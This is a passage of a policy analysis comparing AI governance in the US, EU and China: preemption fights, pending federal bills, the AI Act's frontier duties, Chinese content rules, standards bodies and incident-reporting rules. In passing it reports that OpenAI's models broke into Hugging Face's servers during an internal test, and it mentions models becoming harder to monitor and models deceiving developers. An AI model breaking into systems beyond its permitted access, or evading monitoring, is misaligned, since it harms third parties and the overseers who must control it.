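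On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of the three laws called on frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said the framework would not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They were asking for another voluntary promise because none of their laws, the strongest in any state, requires companies to slow down.

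### Attempts to override the states

The AI industry has repeatedly asked Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to sue states over AI laws and attached conditions to some federal funding (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2025). Congress had declined to enact similar funding conditions earlier that year. Members of Congress, including Republicans, had opposed a leaked draft of the order, and the final version limited the federal legislation it called for (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the law firm DWT (2025) considered the states certain to challenge any concrete step.

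In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a compromise that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as setting uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

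OpenAI proposed what the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and stop the states from adding anything. Companies would keep their present duties, but California could not later require a pause.

In September, a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for binding federal standards that would let states set stricter ones. By then, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House (Saxena, 2026), but none had reached a floor vote.

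In June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear statutory process. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

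### The bills of December 2026

By early December Congress had three serious proposals, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they go:

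| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | The government can block a dangerous model | A developer needs approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
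| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator can require them |

The SAFE AI Act would write into law several measures that companies have so far only discussed. CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

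The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If it became law in March 2027, the delayed measures would start in September 2028. That delay is more than twice the estimated American lead over China.

If the three proposals have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control that Congress, which should help, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

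### What would survive a political change

The table sets out how each kind of rule would probably fare if the president, Congress or relations with China changed:

| Rule | New president | New Congress | Change in relations with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Could end both in a day | Could replace them with a statute | Officials could alter the secret thresholds without telling the public |
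| Export controls on models | Could stop using them or use them more | Could confirm, limit or remove authority over remote access | Worse relations would strengthen the case for using them |
| September accord | Could abandon it | Could write it into law | Companies could cite Chinese competition as a reason to leave |
| State laws | Stay in force | Could override them | No direct effect, though a closer race would help the case for overriding them |
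| A federal statute, if one passes | Stays in force, but the president influences enforcement | Could amend or repeal it | Could lead officials to enforce it more or less strictly |

The state laws are the most secure of the existing rules. They survived a change of federal policy, an executive order aimed at them and several proposals in Congress. But they mostly require disclosure. The power to withdraw a model has a far greater effect, but it depends on a contested reading of export law and on the commerce secretary's views, which can change quickly.

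A federal statute could make that power more predictable, but politics would still affect enforcement. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary. A future administration that disliked the SAFE AI Act could approve every model while the law remained in force.

Rivalry with China can push the American government to loosen AI rules or to tighten them. In December 2025 the administration opposed state AI laws because it wanted the United States to win the AI race. Six months later, it switched off two of the most advanced American models, citing the danger of foreign military intelligence.

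## European and Chinese law under outside pressure

Safety rules should last longer in law than in a company's own framework, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes. The EU and China can test this because both have binding AI rules and both have come under American pressure. The US government has attacked the EU's rules as unfair to American companies and restricted China's access to chips. The EU has postponed a large part of its AI Act but kept the duties for frontier models. China enforces detailed rules on AI content and handles catastrophic risk mainly through guidance.

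### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Under Article 53, companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

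Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's cancelled order. Article 55 has no competitor clause, so a developer must run the tests even if a rival skips them.

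These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, while California's law allows fines of $1 million per violation.

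### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves open how much testing is enough and when a risk is too high. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts drafted it. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) says signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

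The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to examine four severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that companies must make specific people responsible for managing, monitoring and independently checking these risks, and give them enough money, information and computing power.

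Signatories still set their own risk levels, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator now reads the framework and can question it.

The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the three Chinese companies did not sign. TechInformed reports that Meta thought the code would set Europe "down the wrong path", while xAI objected to "overreach" in the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright.

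Mistral signed the code although it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. The code requires a company to send its framework to the AI Office, but it requires a public summary only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. A developer could therefore meet its legal duties without making its framework public.

The code is also weaker than the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Following one does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. A company that left the code would still have to assess and reduce risks under Article 55, but the explicit promise to stop if a risk is unacceptable appears only in the voluntary code.

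### The first months of enforcement

In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a corporate blog post" (Gao 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The duty to report serious incidents had by then been in force for almost a year. It is debatable whether that duty covered an internal test, but regulators can't respond quickly if they depend on company blogs to learn of incidents.

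The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

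These questions are an advantage over the Seoul commitments, under which no official could demand an answer. But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic alone had moved about 150 engineers to security work that spring. An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check them, and the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The duties for frontier models have survived politically, but the Commission has yet to show that it would seriously penalise a company that ignored them.

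### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It left the timetable for general-purpose models alone:

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
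| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market; unchanged for new ones |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

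The delay can have effects long after 2027. If a company sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. For example, if a company launches a tool for sorting job applications in November 2027, a private employer could buy that version in 2030 and the tool would still be exempt.

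The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff in using AI and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. But it strengthened the AI Office, giving it sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only delay its requirements. Consumer advocates had the opposite complaint, with Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch telling Euronews (2025) that people could be refused a loan by a biased model without knowing it. Both can be right, because a delay leaves people unprotected for longer and doesn't simplify the eventual rules.

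### Why the EU delayed

The official explanation is that the tools for compliance were late, and strong evidence supports it. Companies can use European technical standards to show that a high-risk system complies. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. That month the standards bodies said the work would probably continue into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). In October they adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). National governments were late too. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission who their point of contact for supervision was.

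These problems were visible well before the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, so it did not invent them as an excuse. They explain why there was a delay better than they explain its length.

Industry lobbying may help explain the length of the delay. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies, had asked for at least 12 months between the publication of standards and the start of the high-risk duties. If the standards arrive in December 2026, the first new deadline gives companies exactly 12 months. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, sets this and other lobbyists' demands beside the Commission's text. The two campaign groups also put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023.

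The matching text shows that lobbyists got something they wanted, but not that they caused it. A year is a reasonable time to adapt to new standards, so officials could have chosen it without the lobbying. The industry also didn't get everything it wanted. CCIA, another association of large technology companies, wanted a higher computing threshold for systemic risk, but Euronews reports that the proposal left the threshold unchanged. DigitalEurope wanted to end the requirement that companies register systems they had judged not to be high-risk after all. The Commission proposed this, but the final law kept a simpler form of registration.

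Worry about competitiveness clearly influenced the wider package. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times report, described the plan as part of an effort to compete with the United States and China, and Verdict (2025) mentions a letter from 46 chief executives. The final law, however, justifies the new dates by citing delays in setting up standards and authorities, as well as compliance costs. Competitiveness is a well-documented motive for simplifying EU rules, but there is less evidence that it determined this delay.

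There is good evidence that the US put pressure on the EU. Verdict reports that the US Mission to the EU lobbied against the Code of Practice and that Trump threatened tariffs over European digital rules. A senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act. Officials feared that Trump might cut off intelligence or weapons for Ukraine. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson had dismissed calls for a pause in July 2025, so the Commission changed its position within four months.

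Whether that pressure changed the law is much less certain, because the only evidence is the timing and an anonymous official's account. The standards were also running late in those months, which is another possible explanation. If Washington had dictated the outcome, the obvious duties to postpone would have been those for frontier models, which fall mostly on American companies. Those duties stayed on schedule, and the Commission endorsed the code that the US Mission had opposed.

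The EU's legislative procedure made the AI Act more durable than a company's policy. Changing the Act took eight months of public argument, and Parliament and the member states altered the Commission's proposal before adopting it. Nobody could remove Article 55 in a day, the way Trump removed Biden's reporting rules. Critics still thought Europe had caved in to Big Tech, Reuters (2026) reported after the provisional deal in May.

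### What Chinese law covers

Chinese law on generative AI mainly regulates the content that models produce for the public. Since 15 August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have prohibited output that undermines state power, promotes terrorism or discriminates, among other things. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. The measures do not apply to research or to systems that a company does not offer to the public in China.

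Since 1 September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Where content could mislead people, the label must be visible or audible. Files must carry hidden information identifying the service that produced them, and online platforms must check for this information and warn users. The EU's comparable labelling requirement started 11 months later.

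An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 gave China's Cybersecurity Law its first article on AI. The article supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and stronger safety supervision, but it sets no test that a frontier model must pass. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, or roughly €1.2 million.

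China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to the concerns in the Bletchley Declaration. A national standards committee issued it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The second version discusses the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the danger that people could lose control of advanced systems. The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it has not broken the law.

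In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments organised by a domestic industry alliance. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data, be more transparent and support safety research. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these did not include a promise to stop developing a model if its risks could not be kept below a threshold.

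Chinese regulators enforce the content rules. The Cyberspace Administration, China's main internet regulator, reported in June 2025 that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that models must pass government safety and content reviews before release. The reviews do not cover later changes, which is a large gap because many leading Chinese models are open and anyone can retrain them. Another gap is that the generative AI measures exempt systems that are not public. They would not apply if a Chinese model broke into a company's servers during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, although other laws might.

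### Will Beijing act on catastrophic risk?

Optimists point out that Chinese officials have come to share more of Western researchers' concerns. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly, and the revised framework fits that argument. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration and has held talks with Washington. The Chinese government can act fast when it wants to. Its generative AI measures took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

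Sceptics point to what Beijing encourages companies to build. Hajdari sees no sign that Beijing wants to slow down, citing President Xi's call in July 2026 for countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. She also cites a Stanford comparison in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. Beijing has little reason to make its companies pause while they are catching up.

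Beijing takes these dangers seriously enough to study them, as optimists say, but it has not yet made its developers give up much because of them. A rule that required companies to test models for weapons or loss-of-control risks, and let them continue training only if the results were acceptable, would be much better evidence of commitment than another framework. So would a case in which regulators held back a capable model because of those risks.

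American policy may be making this less likely. Industry observers cited by Hajdari say that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability. If export controls contribute to that shortage, a measure that Washington defends on safety grounds is also reducing safety work in China.

Chinese law is less exposed to foreign pressure than the AI Act, because China doesn't depend on the United States for its defence and has its own reasons to control information. China's content rules will probably last. But the government could loosen or tighten them with a single decision, and companies and citizens have few ways to resist either change.

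### Has the Brussels effect reached AI?

Supporters of the AI Act hoped that it would change what companies did outside Europe too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012: companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they want access to the EU market and find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. The effect does not require other governments to copy the law, though some may. Bradford set out five conditions, which frontier AI meets only in part:

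| Condition | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| The market is too large to abandon | Mostly met: the largest American developers stayed |
| Regulators have the skill and power to enforce the rules | Partly met: strong legal powers, but 36 people to evaluate models |
| The rules are stricter than elsewhere | Mostly met for frontier models, though Washington briefly imposed harsher controls |
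| Companies cannot escape by moving | Met: the Act applies to foreign developers that supply the EU |
| Separate versions for different markets are impractical | Mixed: safety training is hard to divide, while release dates and licences are easy |

The last condition matters most. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons would gain little by training a less careful version for Americans. But it can easily keep a product out of Europe. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence that denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models.

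The signatures on the Code of Practice are mostly evidence that companies want to sell in Europe, not of a Brussels effect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks had helped to shape the EU's rules, so in their case much of the influence went from the companies to the EU.

Signing the EU code in 2025 did not stop Anthropic from removing the commitment to pause from its worldwide policy in February 2026. The Commission could not yet impose fines, so the result might have been different six months later, when it could.

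Labelling may prove a better case. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, according to Gao, and OpenAI has extended its marking systems to audio. A company that builds such a system for Europe has little reason to switch it off elsewhere. But China required labels first, so the EU would be only partly responsible if they became universal.

The evidence supports only a weak Brussels effect for severe risks. The EU made several leading developers accountable to a regulator, but neither Meta nor any Chinese developer accepted the code, and nobody has shown that a company made its models safer worldwide because of the Act. A convincing test would compare a developer's safety practices inside and outside Europe before and after enforcement began.

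The EU itself doesn't seem to be relying on the effect. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, it renewed its push for a global AI pact in November 2026, hoping that Trump's midterm losses would make one easier to reach. EU officials warned that fierce competition was pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing.

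## How rival blocs shape technical standards

When a law requires a company to test its AI, governments usually leave it to engineers on a standards committee to specify the test. The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not yet apply, partly because such a committee has not finished its work. Whoever writes the specification decides much of what the law requires in practice. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, calls becoming the world's norm-setter for AI "no small feat". China and the United States are each gathering groups of countries that could help them do it.

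### How a document becomes a standard

SC 42, the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), works in five steps:

1. A member proposes a project. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve it, and at least five must supply experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment, and the group revises the draft until it has settled most objections.
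4. National standards bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, after one more vote if the technical content has changed.

Each country on the ISO/IEC committee for AI standards has one vote, whatever its size. If 40 countries vote, 11 can block a draft, so two rival blocs with 11 votes each can block each other's texts. This favours documents that describe procedures over documents that set limits. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, requires an organisation to have a process for assessing the risks of its AI, but does not specify any capability at which a developer must stop.

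Developing a standard often takes about three years. The UN's panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, a test designed around one-hour tasks would, after 36 months, apply to agents capable of tasks lasting between 35 and 512 hours. A standard that lists particular dangerous tasks would probably be out of date by then, though one for keeping records can remain useful.

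### How a voluntary document gains force

Nobody has to follow an ISO standard until a buyer, a legislature, a court or a trade rule makes it matter.

Procurement is the simplest way to give a technical standard force. If a health ministry buys only from companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that wants the contract needs the certificate. Lawmakers can also attach a legal benefit to a standard. Under the AI Act, a company's high-risk system is presumed to comply if it follows a European standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's official journal. The company may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that its method is good enough.

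Standards affect liability because judges need a benchmark for reasonable care. Texas's AI law, for example, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the risk framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a comparable one.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) expects its members to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and a regulation that follows one is harder to challenge as a trade barrier. A closed group of countries cannot easily produce such standards. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges refused to treat a dolphin-protection scheme as an international standard because countries could join it only by invitation. An AI organisation open to every state would have a better claim to set international standards than a group of chosen partners. These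 rules cover goods, however, and much AI is provided as an online service.

### Who writes AI standards

The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, runs SC 42's secretariat. An American president therefore can't withdraw the United States from the committee by memorandum, as he can from a UN agency. This makes standards work less exposed to politics than most of the commitments made since 2023.

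JTC 21, a committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is writing the standards for the AI Act and approved the first of them in 2026. Its work for the Act covers high-risk uses, while frontier developers rely on the Code of Practice. JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard is built around an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The EU differs from both of its rivals here, since China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard and several large American companies hold certificates under it.

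NIST does not write binding standards. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and its AI centre, CAISI, mainly helps industry develop its own standards. In February 2026, CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how they identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do.

China's TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, works closely with the country's internet regulator and writes the most exact tests of the four. Under its 2024 document on generative AI, a company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. The company must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These figures became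 important because regulators used the document when deciding whether a service could register. The tests mostly check for forbidden content, so a model could pass them all and still be capable of hacking into a bank.

People who worry about Chinese influence on standards often count leadership posts and proposals. The US-China Business Council reported in 2020 that the number of ISO committee secretariats held by China had risen by 73% since 2011. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies had made every recent submission on surveillance technology to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Leadership was more evenly spread in SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, where the first five working groups had leaders from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

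Counts of each country's committee chairs and proposals are an incomplete measure of its influence on standards. SC 42's first chair, Wael William Diab, was an American who worked for the Chinese company Huawei at the time, so he could count for either side. A country that gets one important definition changed in another's draft may have more influence than one that submits 20 proposals nobody uses. The counts also leave out specifications that never pass through a national committee, including some of the most widely used. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI models to tools and data, in 2024, and competitors including OpenAI and Google adopted it within months.

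### China's new organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could give China another place to promote its standards. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report by SESEC, the office that represents European standards bodies in China. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's population, though national population figures add up to about 40%.

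*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems work together among the new organisation's main functions. India's World also includes standards in the organisation's mandate. A Council of members will take decisions and may set up working groups.

The agreement states safety aims but sets no tests. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the organisation is to help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Sun and Zhou (2026), writing for China's state news agency in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, reported that membership would not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or on its cooperation with others. The first of the three priorities they list is training and technology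 for developing countries.

The organisation is not yet running. China's legislature approved the agreement to establish it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members at the time to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Experts disagree about how much the World AI Cooperation Organization will matter for standards. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that institutions shape accepted practice by training officials and building networks. Members could then promote China's approach in more influential bodies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks the organization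 mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents.

Blablová's account fits the evidence so far. Hajdari reports that President Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The organisation has published no standard. Caster's mechanism could still work later, because an official who learns to test AI with Chinese methods may go on to write a ministry's purchasing rules. China also intends to write more of those methods, and an official at the July conference in Shanghai promised to speed up work on "key standards", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

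### What the American-led groups ask for

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as its seven founders. Ten partners joined at the initiative's second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and ITIF counted 25 by August.

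Pax Silica's founding declaration is nonbinding, so it requires nothing on safety. Its members present it as economic policy. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives secure and resilient supply chains as the EU's reason for signing, and the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) describes the same aim. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* records criticisms that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and oddly leaves out Canada and Mexico.

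The separate statement on AI that 35 countries signed at the June summit commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, said Washington viewed danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", The National (2026) reported. That view leaves out much of what worried the Seoul ministers, including models that evade human oversight.

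A platform for tracking chips and minerals could matter more than the declaration. Tanner and colleagues describe American funding for the platform, which would record where these goods originate and speed their shipment, starting with Panama's ports. If it works, the US government plans to extend it to other Pax Silica economies. Its data format could then become a standard without a committee vote. Records of where AI chips went might also help verify a future limit on computing power, although nobody has proposed using the platform for that.

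The American AI exports programme comes from an executive order of July 2025. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data systems to models and applications, with government help with financing. Each package must include measures to secure its AI models and systems, but the order does not require a test for dangerous capabilities. A foreign ministry that bought a package would also get the supplier's way of logging events and controlling access, which would be expensive to change later.

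The plan at the G7's June 2026 summit in Évian was for democracies to define frontier AI standards together. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, urged the G7 to accept the offer of AI standards but make them enforceable. The leaders made firmer commitments concerning children, including age-appropriate AI and joint action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents. A G7 frontier standard would cover the home countries of most leading developers, but it would need a regulator or a law to make developers comply.

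None of these groups is closed. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Countries that buy technology from both sides have good reason to prefer standards that work with both. Hajdari reports that on the day of the Shanghai signing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to argue against "AI sovereignty" and to call building rival systems from scratch a waste of resources.

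### One incident under four sets of rules

Incident reporting is a good subject for a comparison because every government claims to want it and it does little to slow anyone down. Recorded AI incidents have also risen, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to figures cited in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) for China's World Internet Conference. The underlying database draws on news stories, so part of that increase reflects press attention.

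| Text | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely; other catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office; an appropriate authority in urgent cases |
| EU AI Act, with deadlines from the Code of Practice | Deaths, disrupted infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches and other serious harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
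| China's cybersecurity incident measures, 2025 | Larger security incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's data | 4 hours for most network operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Internet regulator, or the sector's authority and the police |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the organisation's own plan covers | None | Users of the system |

The deadlines do not conflict. Suppose a company learns of a serious breach at nine on a Monday morning, and all three legal systems apply. It must report in China by one that afternoon, in the EU by Saturday, and in California by the Tuesday of the week after next. New York's 72-hour deadline would fall on Thursday morning. A company with staff on call day and night could meet all of them by working to the Chinese deadline.

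The definitions are a bigger problem. Suppose a model under internal test enters another company's servers but nobody is hurt, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. California's rule on loss of control would not apply, because it requires a death or injury. Its rule on deception might, but only if the model had deceived its own developer to get round its controls and the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. The European code would allow five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, if the duty covers a model that is not yet on the market. Under the Chinese measures, the company whose network was attacked would have to report the breach if it was large enough, but the developer's duty is much less clear. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a plan for informing users, who may not include the victim.

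The texts overlap on disasters but leave a gap on near misses, from which other developers could learn most before anyone dies. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting format with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Using the format is voluntary, so it can make reports comparable but can't require developers to file them.

A developer selling in all three markets would need one internal log broad enough for every definition, then separate reports for each authority. That is manageable, but secrecy would cause more trouble. China's Data Security Law forbids a company to hand data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval, so a European or American investigator might not get the records. The US government would dislike an American company telling the Chinese government within hours about a weakness the company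 had not yet fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoid the problem by not offering their models in China. Chinese developers with customers abroad are more likely to face it.

### Will rivalry split safety practice or raise the standard?

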